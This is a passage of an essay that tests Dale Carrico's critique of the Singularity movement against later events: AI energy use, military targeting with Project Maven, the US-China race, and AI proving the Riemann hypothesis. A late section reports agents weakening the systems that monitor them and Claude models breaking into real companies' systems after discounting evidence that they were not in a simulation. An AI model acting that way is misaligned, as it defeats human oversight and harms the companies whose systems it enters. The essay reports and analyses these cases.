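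Carrico's claim that nobody could debate geoengineering was wrong in this case, since a city council debated a particular machine and made a decision. His view that affected people should judge a technology's specific risks fits the case well. But a city council can protect only its own residents, and no elected body represents everyone who depends on the monsoon. A council that stops a harmless test may also leave those people knowing less about a method another country might use anyway. Cascio's answer was to involve people outside science early and publish the research.

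The need for oversight of solar geoengineering research has grown. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, describes an increase in investment and calls for inclusive, accountable oversight.

### AI as the new engineering solution

Some technology leaders now expect AI to solve climate change. Sam Altman's 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that would eventually become commonplace. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, went further at a conference in Washington that October. He said countries would miss their climate goals anyway, and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Like advocates of a Plan B, Schmidt started from the failure of politics. He drew the conclusion that Carrico feared, that society should not restrict an energy-hungry industry now because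 its product may solve the problem later. But he presented this as a bet, which can be judged by how likely AI is to succeed.

Most of the useful figures come from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Quantity | IEA figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres in 2025 | 485 TWh, up 17 per cent in a year | Estimate of actual use |
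| Electricity used by data centres in 2030 | 950 TWh, about 3 per cent of world demand | Projection |
| Data-centre emissions in 2035 | About 350 million tonnes, double the present level and about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total | Projection |
| Energy that well-documented uses of AI could save by 2035 | Over 13 exajoules, equal to 3 per cent of final energy consumption | Potential, if obstacles to adoption disappear |
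| Extra energy demand in 2035 from AI-driven economic growth | 1 to 4 per cent | Economic modelling |

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the total and accounted for roughly a twelfth of that year's growth. Not all of this was for AI, but consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but far more people are using AI, and some ask it for videos or long pieces of work that take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Data centres are therefore a small but fast-growing part of the climate problem. Developers in the United States are also planning to burn gas on site because grid connections take too long. The IEA expects 15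 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States.

The possible savings look much larger than the data centres' consumption, since 13 exajoules is about 3,600 TWh. But nobody has measured them yet, and faster economic growth could cancel them. The obstacles are also mundane. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier to using AI, and that fragmented data and worries about privacy and security also held them back. Training staff and opening up data would help them use existing AI, and a superintelligence would face the same limits on access to data.

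Some benefits have been measured. Google reported in 2016 that an AI system had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40 per cent. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular service in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 per cent over physics-based models on measures including the paths of tropical cyclones. Better forecasts save lives and help grid operators plan for wind and sunshine. However, they mostly help people adapt to climate change, and people who receive earlier warnings still need somewhere to go.

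### Targets and promises

Carrico's argument implies that people who expect a technical solution will weaken their commitments. The best-documented cases are slightly different: two technology companies reported higher emissions in 2024 but did not drop their 2030 targets in those reports. Microsoft, which promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, reported that its emissions had risen by 29 per cent, largely because it was building data centres. Google, which aimed for net-zero emissions by 2030, reported that its emissions were 48 per cent higher than in 2019, and also blamed data centres in part.

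In both cases the AI business made a climate target harder to reach. That is harmful, but it differs from relaxing a target because future AI is expected to make it unnecessary. Schmidt recommended something close to that, but his remark does not show that any government took his advice. To confirm Carrico's prediction, a critic would need to find a ministry or company that gave expected AI discoveries as its reason for cutting emissions less. The absence of a clear case does not refute him either, because such reasons may influence people who never write them down.

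### What cheap solar power shows

Singularitarians and oil executives can both reply that technical progress has already done much to address climate change. The price of electricity from new large solar farms fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) found that in 2025, for the first time, solar power contributed more than any other source to growth in the world's energy supply. Emissions from power generation stayed flat that year although electricity use rose by 3 per cent. The IEA forecasts that renewables and nuclear power will supply half of the world's electricity by 2030, according to the trade publication REGlobal.

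A technoprogressive can accept nearly all of this. Carrico wanted loans for solar panels and public investment in renewable energy, and he criticised Tillerson for rejecting such technologies. He would add that governments helped make panels cheap. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity in 2000, China supported its manufacturers, and companies learned to make better panels as they made more. The IEA likewise concludes that energy policies and technologies will affect demand much more than any economic growth from AI.

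The example should also lead technoprogressives to revise one of Carrico's emphases. He tended to treat political will as scarce, but people agree to cut emissions more readily when it costs them less, so an engineer who halves the price of a solar panel also changes the politics. Price does not settle everything, though. REGlobal also reports that coal will still be the largest single source of electricity in 2030, and that power-sector emissions will plateau until then rather than fall. Owners rarely close a working coal plant just because a new solar farm would be cheaper to build, and somebody has to decide what happens to the miners. Governments also could not all have waited for solar power to become cheap, because early purchases helped bring the price down.

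## Militarism and the race to build superintelligence

Armed forces were among the early buyers who made computers cheap. Carrico thought military involvement should worry anyone who feared a very powerful AI. On 29 October 2007, in one of the posts that led up to *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, he told Michael Anissimov that people who were serious about the danger would be campaigning against militarism.

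### Carrico's anti-militarist programme

The argument takes up only a few sentences of a long and mostly mocking reply.

1. Building anything like a superintelligence would take great resources and official permission.
2. If a small independent group came close, the authorities would shut its laboratory and jail its members as criminals or terrorists.
3. So only large companies and armed forces could finish the work.
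4. They already use automated weapons, malware and information warfare for bad ends, and would use a more powerful system the same way.
5. Anyone who fears such a system should therefore try to reduce their power and secrecy.

Carrico wanted to end secret budgets and operations and to support international tribunals for war crimes and human rights. He also wanted to make war unprofitable, but did not explain how. His programme included joint policing of malware and conventions on automated weapons. People could defend all of these measures even if the forecasts of superintelligence were wrong.

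He was right about resources, since the Singularity Institute never built a powerful AI and the companies that now lead the field spend billions of dollars on chips and electricity. But he was wrong to expect the police to close the small laboratories that set out to build human-level AI. No government did so, and investors competed to fund these laboratories. He also treated companies and armed forces as a single interest, although companies did most of the building and the armed forces became their customers.

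The programme deals mainly with people who would use AI to do harm. Singularitarians also feared a machine that nobody could control, which a peaceful and open democracy might build by mistake. Ending secret budgets would help outsiders notice the mistake, but they would still need to know how to correct it.

### Existential risk and the war on terror

Carrico also thought that talk of existential risk helped the institutions he wanted to weaken. In a list of charges that P2P Foundation reprinted, he compared it to "war-on-terror" rhetoric and said that it made such rhetoric worse and benefited those who already hold power. The October 2007 post suggests that frightened people are easier to persuade, and that established interests can then sell them "absurdly expensive centralized programs".

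The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the American government to treat a 1 per cent chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Carrico's Professor Zed, with his invented 5 per cent, reasons in nearly the same way. A careful Singularitarian instead multiplies the harm by its probability, which gives a 1 per cent chance a hundredth of the weight of a certainty.

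Some of the remedies are also alike. In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom considered whether civilisation might need near-universal surveillance if a technology ever let individuals destroy cities easily, though he did not recommend adopting it now. Yudkowsky went further in *Time* magazine in March 2023, calling for an international halt to large AI training runs and writing that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant that states should enforce an international agreement as they enforce other laws, by force if necessary. But such a strike would depend on secret intelligence about what a building contained, and that intelligence could be wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist.

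Whether the talk favours incumbents depends on which policy people ask for. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. A licence costs a large company little and may keep out a small one, so critics had reason to suspect his motives. Carrico's charge fits licensing much better than it fits a halt, which would badly hurt the same large company.

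### Correia on sponsors and soldiers

David Correia, who taught American studies at the University of New Mexico, criticized the Singularity movement in the left-wing magazine CounterPunch after the fifth Singularity Summit, held in San Francisco in August 2010. He argued that a "malevolent coterie of military and corporate interests" sponsored the movement, and that it had shifted hopes of progress from public institutions to individual self-improvement. He wondered why left-wing websites were charmed by it instead of asking how military-funded technologies would become egalitarian.

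His examples vary in quality.

| Correia's claim | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil pursued a research collaboration with the US Army | Partly. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes himself as one of five members of a group that advised the Army on its research priorities, which is a close tie but not joint research. |
| Stanford University hosted the first Singularity Summit, in 2006 | Correct. But Correia later writes as if the Singularity Institute spoke for Stanford, and it was an independent charity. |
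| Google and other corporate sponsors created Singularity University | Partly. Google gave early money, but Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it, and it was separate from the Singularity Institute. |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded dozens of ideas drawn from the movement | Doubtful. DARPA paid for brain implants and advanced artificial limbs, but it had funded AI since the 1960s, long before there was a movement to borrow from. |

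Correia missed a stronger tie between the Singularity Institute and the military. Peter Thiel, the institute's most important early donor, had also co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company whose first backers included the CIA's investment fund. Palantir later built the targeting software that American forces used against Iran. Thiel could thus support research on benevolent machines and software for war at the same time, without either interfering with the other. But sharing a patron with Palantir does not make the institute a military project, and nothing in its published plans suggests that it was one.

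He also compared the movement to the eugenics campaigns of the early twentieth century, when American states sterilised tens of thousands of people. That history is a good reason to ask who controls genetic technology, but it has little bearing on AI. The comparison is also unfair to transhumanists such as Hughes, just as Carrico's similar charge was.

### Hughes and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Hughes shared some of these worries about armies but wanted to work through existing agreements between governments. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, he complained that nobody had mentioned the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and he urged the audience to discuss what AI might become with the officials who negotiated such controls.

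The Wassenaar Arrangement is not a treaty. It had 33 founding members, not the 40 Hughes mentioned, though others joined later. Members agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and tell one another about some of their sales. Each government decides for itself which exports to license. The lists already covered powerful computers and encryption software, so Hughes was right that states had found ways to control software as well as weapons.

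But the arrangement covers only exports, so it would not stop a company from building a dangerous system at home. Members decide by consensus, and they include Russia but not China. In October 2022, the United States acted alone to keep advanced AI chips from China, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Those rules are the nearest thing to what Hughes proposed, but he wanted countries to act together against a common danger, and the United States used the rules to stay ahead of China. They have made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models, but have also given China a reason to make its own chips.

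Hughes acknowledged that an international police force for rogue software would probably need powerful AI of its own. He questioned how well people could control it, comparing the problem to a soldier controlling an elephant on a battlefield, and suggested keeping human minds in charge of any such system. He also thought an international AI project could follow the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5 per cent of its funding to study ethical, legal and social questions.

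### Maven in Somalia and Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software analyse drone video. Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in it, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract. This was the kind of organising that Carrico had recommended, and it worked on Google for several years, until the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025. The protests did not stop Maven, because Palantir took on much of the work. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that Palantir had won a five-year contract that year to extend the system to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands.

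Supporters of military AI say it will spare civilians by making strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced harm. The companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports an increase in deaths. The increase does not prove that the software was to blame, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. But the lack of evidence that Maven reduced harm is enough to put the burden of proof on the supporters.

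The system got a far larger test when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's figure averages one target every 86 seconds. This average gives an idea of how much there was to check, though not of how long anyone spent on each target, since planners can prepare targets well in advance.

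The speed did not win the war, which was still going on nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the targeting systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The school in Minab

On that first day American missiles also hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Nobody has published a final death toll. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave an early figure of at least 175 and described a Pentagon finding that an American "targeting error" had caused the strike. The administration has still not directly accepted responsibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran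 strikes*.

Outdated data is the best available explanation for the strike. Middle East Eye relays a New York Times report that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff trusted the recommendations too much, and work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed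 to U.S. Strike*, adds that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours what they had hit.

Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people who took part in or heard about an internal review, so the outline is more reliable than the details. The extent of the software's role is still disputed. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final call. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

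The legality of the strike is also contested. The UN mission concluded that the strike was aimed at the school and had not missed the nearby Guard compound. It could still have been a mistake if a faulty record listed the school as a barracks. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

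Carrico's programme would have addressed much of what seems to have gone wrong. He wanted less military secrecy. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. He also wanted tribunals, but none has authority that the United States accepts. A machine with friendly motives would not have helped if it had used the same file. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They also need time to question it and a commander who will listen.

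This is a reason to doubt that having a human approve the final step will ensure adequate human control, though it does not count against fears of superintelligence, which concern systems much more capable than Maven.

Commercial and military interests have also begun to defend each other. In June 2026 the Trump administration went to court in support of one of Elon Musk's data centres, arguing that the military had used his company's AI to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). The administration was citing a military use as a reason to protect a private business, which is close to what Carrico meant by "corporate-militarists". Political pressure can also change how a company presents itself. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Palantir's new emphasis on protecting civilians as preparation for a divided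 Washington.

### The race with China

Vinge argued against bans on the grounds that a rival would get there first, and companies and officials now make the same argument about China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lost the right to use copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". That July the White House published its own plan, *Winning the Race*, which put removing regulation near the top. A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

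Competition with China has been used to justify very different requests. OpenAI wanted freer use of other people's writing. Amodei wanted stricter limits on chip exports, so that democracies would have a lead and could use some of it to work on safety. The investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks fears of hostile AI are absurd, wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk was China winning. Since the same threat supports what each of them already wanted, there is reason to ask for evidence of it.

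The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is mixed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued in a 2025 paper that American talk of such a race went well beyond the evidence about China, whose government mostly emphasised using AI in industry and public services. But the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said that he is aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of going on to superintelligence. China is a strong competitor in AI and its armed forces want the technology too, but this does not show that its leaders are racing to build a machine that could escape their control.

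People worried about superintelligence have studied why a race to build it would be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how much of its capability to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the more it gave up, the lower the chance of disaster. If every team knows how capable the others are and considers losing as bad as a disaster, the leader can give up no more than its lead over the second team. A leader with a capability of 0.9 against a rival's 0.7 can give up only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The risk rises with more teams, because the gap between the top two tends to shrink, and it falls when the teams are less hostile to each other.

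The numbers are only illustrative, but the model supports Carrico. It implies that anything that makes rivals less afraid of losing to each other also makes them safer, and reducing that fear is a political task. The model also supports Amodei's wish for a lead, provided that the leader uses it for safety work.

### Calls for limits

Many of the people Carrico accused of neglecting militarism later took up parts of his programme. In 2015, thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Asilomar principles of 2017 oppose an arms race in such weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted at the UN General Assembly for further talks on the subject and three voted against, but years of discussion in Geneva had not produced a treaty by the end of 2025.

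They have also asked for limits on AI itself. A March 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2025, MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement under which the United States and China would lead other countries in capping the size of training runs and monitoring chips. The campaigns for a ban on superintelligence are part of the same effort.

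The United States and China, though rivals, have made small agreements on AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither commitment slowed AI development at any company.

### Whether the warnings slowed the race or started it

There is direct evidence that the Singularity movement helped start the race. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the August 2010 summit that Correia attacked, met Thiel through it, and soon persuaded him to invest in DeepMind, their new AI company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group who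 thought OpenAI was not careful enough left to found Anthropic. Each new company was supposed to make AI safer, but each also gave the existing ones another competitor. Carrico had mocked this reasoning in 2007 as "a Robot God arms race".

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He was probably teasing a critic, but he gave reasons, including that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

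The warnings caused some delays. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019, and spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 but chose not to release it before ChatGPT appeared. But these companies continued their research and kept training larger models in the meantime. No leading developer stopped for the six months that the 2023 letter requested.

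So far, the warnings seem to have sped up the race between companies more than they slowed it, though they probably did not create it. The neural networks behind modern AI came largely from university researchers and Google engineers who had little interest in the Singularity, and companies would have noticed how much money the technology could make. Rivalry between the United States and China has older causes, although DeepMind may have intensified it. Its program AlphaGo beat China's best Go player in May 2017, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

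Those who warned about superintelligence also gave different advice. Some wanted to build it first, which appealed to investors and required nobody's consent, so a few people could act on it within months. Others wanted an agreement not to build it, which would require rival governments to trust or inspect each other. They began to campaign for this in earnest only in 2023, when the AI companies were already rich.

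## Whether the critique depends on AI failing

AI companies have built machines far more capable than most critics of the Singularity movement expected. Their success would refute the critique if it depended on AI failing, but Carrico denied that it did. On Amor Mundi in April 2009, he accused his opponents of turning every discussion into a quarrel about timelines, and wrote, "This isn't a question of 'predictions.'" But he also made predictions, and some of his political conclusions make sense only if those predictions were right.

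### What the critics doubted

Carrico set out his doubts most fully in an exchange with Michael Anissimov on 29 October 2007, in one of the posts that led up to *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* Anissimov had written that the question about intelligence-enhancing technologies was "when" they would arrive, no longer "if". Carrico answered that "if" was still open, and that a "when" far enough away amounts to an "if". He did not think intelligence was supernatural, but he thought people could accept that it was natural and still doubt that engineers would reproduce it.

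He also asked Anissimov to define "intelligence" in a sentence or two. In another discussion on Amor Mundi that month, he refused to talk about feasibility or dates until believers persuaded him that they knew what the word meant. But he did judge feasibility in the same reply, saying that two ways AI might arise, by evolving from computer viruses or by deliberate design, were both "sufficiently close to zero probability" that nobody needed to compare them.

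Some people inside the movement also wanted a definition. Corwin, who reported on the 2007 Singularity Summit for the IEET, described Yudkowsky begging the audience "for the love of cute kittens" to define the word "singularity". She thought defining intelligence mattered more, because it is hard to discuss an intelligence explosion without saying what intelligence is. But people can build a thing before they can define it, just as engineers sold steam engines more than a century before physicists worked out what heat is.

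Carrico also mocked the number of conditions in Anissimov's argument by typing the word "if" more than a dozen times in a row. The arithmetic behind the joke is sound. An outcome that requires five independent steps has a 33 per cent chance if each step is 80 per cent likely, and a 3 per cent chance if each is 50 per cent likely. However, the steps towards powerful AI are not independent, because success at one stage attracts money for the next. Each condition that comes true also leaves one fewer to meet.

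By 2013 Carrico was arguing from the historical record that AI's champions "have always only failed" in expecting it soon. He also wrote that the brain is much more like a gland than a computer. He was right about many past forecasts, such as the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. But every invention fails until the first time it works. A year before Carrico's essay, a neural network, a program that learns from examples, had won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

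Carrico (2009) also appealed to scientific opinion, writing in *achievement of superlative futurology* that no serious scientists shared the movement's preoccupations, and that its supposed leaders had no serious grant money and no standing in any real field. Although this fairly described the Singularity Institute, it was a poor guide to who would take up the idea. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI, has since won a Nobel Prize.

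Richard Jones made a more careful claim, which Carrico quoted with approval. He placed artificial general intelligence among the advances that need conceptual breakthroughs "whose nature or timing simply cannot be predicted". The field did need new ideas, including the 2017 design behind today's language models, and few people predicted them. This unpredictability is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates, but it is also a reason not to be confident that a breakthrough is far away.

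Jones had separate doubts about nanotechnology and mind uploading, which Prisco set out in his review. Jones accepted that living cells prove molecular machines are possible, but he thought the engineer Eric Drexler's rigid designs would have to work against the physics of very small things, which cells have evolved to exploit. He also argued that the brain's molecules process information in an inherently random way, so comparing the brain to a manufactured computer is misleading. He was tentative about whether uploading was impossible in principle but firm that it would not happen to anyone now alive.

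These doubts still look sound, and the success of AI does not weaken them, because today's AI does not copy a brain or need molecular machines. Prisco agreed with Jones about uploading. In January 2016, less than two months before a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, he also advised other transhumanists to accept that superintelligent AI was not "arriving anytime soon".

Ramez Naam, who writes science fiction about linked minds, was another doubter who did not object to the idea in principle. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the futurist George Dvorsky, he said that smarter-than-human machines were possible but much further off than enthusiasts believed. He also doubted that an AI could improve itself in a sudden rush. He argued that for many hard problems, exponentially more computing power yields only steady progress, and that drug research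 had been slowing down even as its tools improved.

Hughes never shared these doubts, and he wanted a social wage partly because he expected machines to become more intelligent than people. A commenter on Carrico's blog who used the name Utilitarian said Hughes expected such AI to evolve out of computer viruses. Carrico, who called Hughes a close friend, found this idea unconvincing. So far Hughes has been right to expect powerful AI, but it hasn't come from where he predicted. His position shows that a technoprogressive can expect AI to succeed.

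### What Carrico did and did not rule out

Carrico told Anissimov that he did not claim "certainty" that nothing like the Singularitarian scenarios would happen, and that he did not entirely dismiss their 5 per cent risk of disaster. He told Utilitarian that he had no objection to democratic deliberation about risks, "including existential risks".

Carrico (2007), in *Pragmatic Science, Not Priestly Science*, wrote that every technical outcome results from particular disputes, funding decisions, regulations and lucky accidents in the laboratory. In 2013 he described progress as depending on "profoundly contingent political struggles among diverse and contentious stakeholders". On this view, a powerful AI would arrive through many piecemeal struggles among the people it affected, rather than on schedule or all at once.

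Carrico never said that powerful AI was impossible, but on 24 October 2007 he predicted that anyone looking for "Robot Gods" in twenty years would find them on the same science-fiction shelves as before. He added that of Yudkowsky and Drexler, only Drexler seemed likely to be remembered at all.

The forecast still has ten months to run, and a machine with godlike powers remains fiction. But Carrico used the forecast to dismiss research that investors now fund on an enormous scale, and Yudkowsky has become much better known than Drexler. Anissimov, whom Carrico was answering, was also partly wrong. He had said that a democratic majority would probably choose to fund such research within a couple of decades, but private investors supplied most of the money, and no electorate voted on it.

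### The record to December 2026

In September 2007 an anonymous commenter on *Still More on Superlativity* asked what AI would have to do before critics agreed that its safety deserved substantial effort. The suggestions included translating better than 90 per cent of human translators, recognising objects better than people do, and solving major open problems in mathematics with proofs people could follow. A regular commenter called jfehlinger, who usually took Carrico's side, replied that those would be "pretty interesting developments".

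On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and a version of 76,000 lines followed within a week of the release.

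AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also begun to speed up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of this speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

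The expectation that AI would fail was wrong. Carrico was wrong both to give deliberately designed AI a probability close to zero and to treat decades of disappointed forecasts as a reason to ignore the next one. METR's estimate also supports Good and Vinge, who argued that intelligent machines would help to produce their successors. It does not yet show the sudden rush that Naam doubted. Doubling the pace of research is a large change, but research could still meet steeper obstacles later.

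The critics were right about the limits of some AI methods. Jfehlinger based his scepticism on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued from the 1960s that nobody could write out human understanding as a list of explicit facts and rules. Programmers never wrote an adequate list, and they got much further with neural networks, which don't need one. Dreyfus had found a real defect in the leading method of his day, but his readers were too quick to assume that no other method would work.

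Some enthusiasts also greatly underestimated the cost. Jfehlinger quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's estimate that $5 million would be enough to create a Singularity from his existing software. He also recalled someone on a Singularitarian mailing list who blamed himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" while trying to program an AI. Utilitarian, who took superintelligence seriously, called Goertzel's estimate ridiculous and said that no project could succeed without extraordinary human resources. Companies have since spent many thousands of times that estimate on AI.

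The Riemann proof also did not make human cooperation look unimportant. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he relied on a language and a body of checked mathematics that many people had built together. Carrico had told Anissimov that this kind of collaboration already had greater intelligence than any imagined machine. He did not foresee that a machine might be one of the collaborators, or that it might do the hardest part.

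### Agents that acted against their makers' intentions

Carrico mocked the idea that programmers might create a "Bad Robot God" by accident. The software dangers he took seriously, such as malware and surveillance, all involve software doing what somebody wants it to do. He left out useful software that causes harm its makers didn't intend.

In 2026 the developers themselves reported such cases. OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), described tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings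 were real.

These incidents show that the basic worry was reasonable. A developer can train a system to be helpful, test it at length and still find it doing something the developer would have forbidden. The incidents did limited damage, though, and we cannot infer from them how likely a catastrophe is.

The incidents also make Carrico's link between Friendly AI and network security more plausible, because the agents mostly misbehaved by breaking into computers or interfering with safeguards. For the same reason, they support Hughes's advice that people worried about AI should join the debate on computer security.

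### Which political claims survive

We can test whether a political claim depends on the technical doubts by supposing that powerful AI is likely and checking whether the claim still follows. The table applies this test to the main claims. A claim marked "independent" does not depend on AI failing, but it may still be false.

| Political claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A technical change is progress only if people share its costs, risks and benefits fairly | Independent | The test is about distribution and applies to a weak machine or a strong one |
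| Everyone should receive an income from what machines produce | Independent | The more work machines do, the more people need another source of income |
| Democracies should limit military secrecy and automated weapons | Independent | Carrico justified these measures by the software of 2007 |
| The people a technology affects should have a say in it | Independent | A more powerful technology affects more people, though they may find it harder to judge |
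| A small group cannot impose the future it has chosen | Weakened | The work took large companies and outside money, but a few executives made many of the main decisions |
| Present needs should come before work on superintelligence | Weakened | The ranking assumed that superintelligence was very unlikely |
| Talk of superintelligence clarifies nothing about real dangers from software | Refuted | It drew attention to a kind of failure that developers now report |
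| Singularitarians may influence today's politics but will hardly affect the technology they imagine | Refuted | People from the movement helped to fund and found leading AI companies |

In 2015 Carrico restated the first of these claims in reply to Jones, who thought there had been progress on balance. Carrico agreed that people had made wonderful discoveries, but wrote on Amor Mundi that the main beneficiaries of new technology had rarely been the people who bore most of its costs and risks. He refused to call such a result progress, even if he gained from it generations later. Some may think this standard too strict, since it would rule out much of the industrial revolution. But an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be an argument against it, because the standard concerns who benefits from technology and who bears the costs and risks.

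The claim that affected people should have a say doesn't depend on doubts about AI either, but it is harder to act on than it was in 2007. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public now has to rely on METR's summary of how quickly Anthropic's AI is improving. METR's access did make a difference, since METR had separately concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

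The ranking of priorities needs the most revision. Carrico put treatable diseases, renewable energy and a basic income ahead of superintelligence. Someone who thinks the chance of superintelligence is almost nil can accept that order without comparing costs, but someone who thinks it could arrive within a few years has to ask what another million dollars would achieve in each field. Medicine might still come first, because doctors know how to prevent many deaths cheaply and nobody knows how much safety a million dollars of AI research buys. But the critic could no longer rely on ridicule and would have to argue the case.

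Carrico's second reason for putting present problems first holds up better. He told Utilitarian that the solutions people find together now become an "archive" they can draw on when later problems arise. Computer security, export controls and independent inspection all began as answers to older problems, and governments now use them for AI. But the archive had no method for making sure that a machine trained on human writing will do what its developers want, so somebody had to begin that work before the need was obvious.

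Jones worried that radical ideas such as uploading could distort scientific priorities, for example by drawing money away from dementia research. Prisco replied that citizens who try to influence research budgets are practising democracy, and that transhumanists are citizens too. That is correct, but the reply does not cover private investment, because voters cannot object to investors' bad choices in the way they can to a science ministry's.

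On Amor Mundi in November 2007, Carrico listed five charges against Superlative talk. The first was that it was "hyperbolically unrealistic" in ways that confused public debate. This charge depended on doubts about whether the promised technologies would work. It is now much weaker for AI, though it still applies to promises of uploading and immortality. Another charge was that such talk encourages elitism and suits people who already hold power. That charge needs evidence about the movement's effects, which AI's success or failure cannot provide.

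### Is distribution now more urgent?

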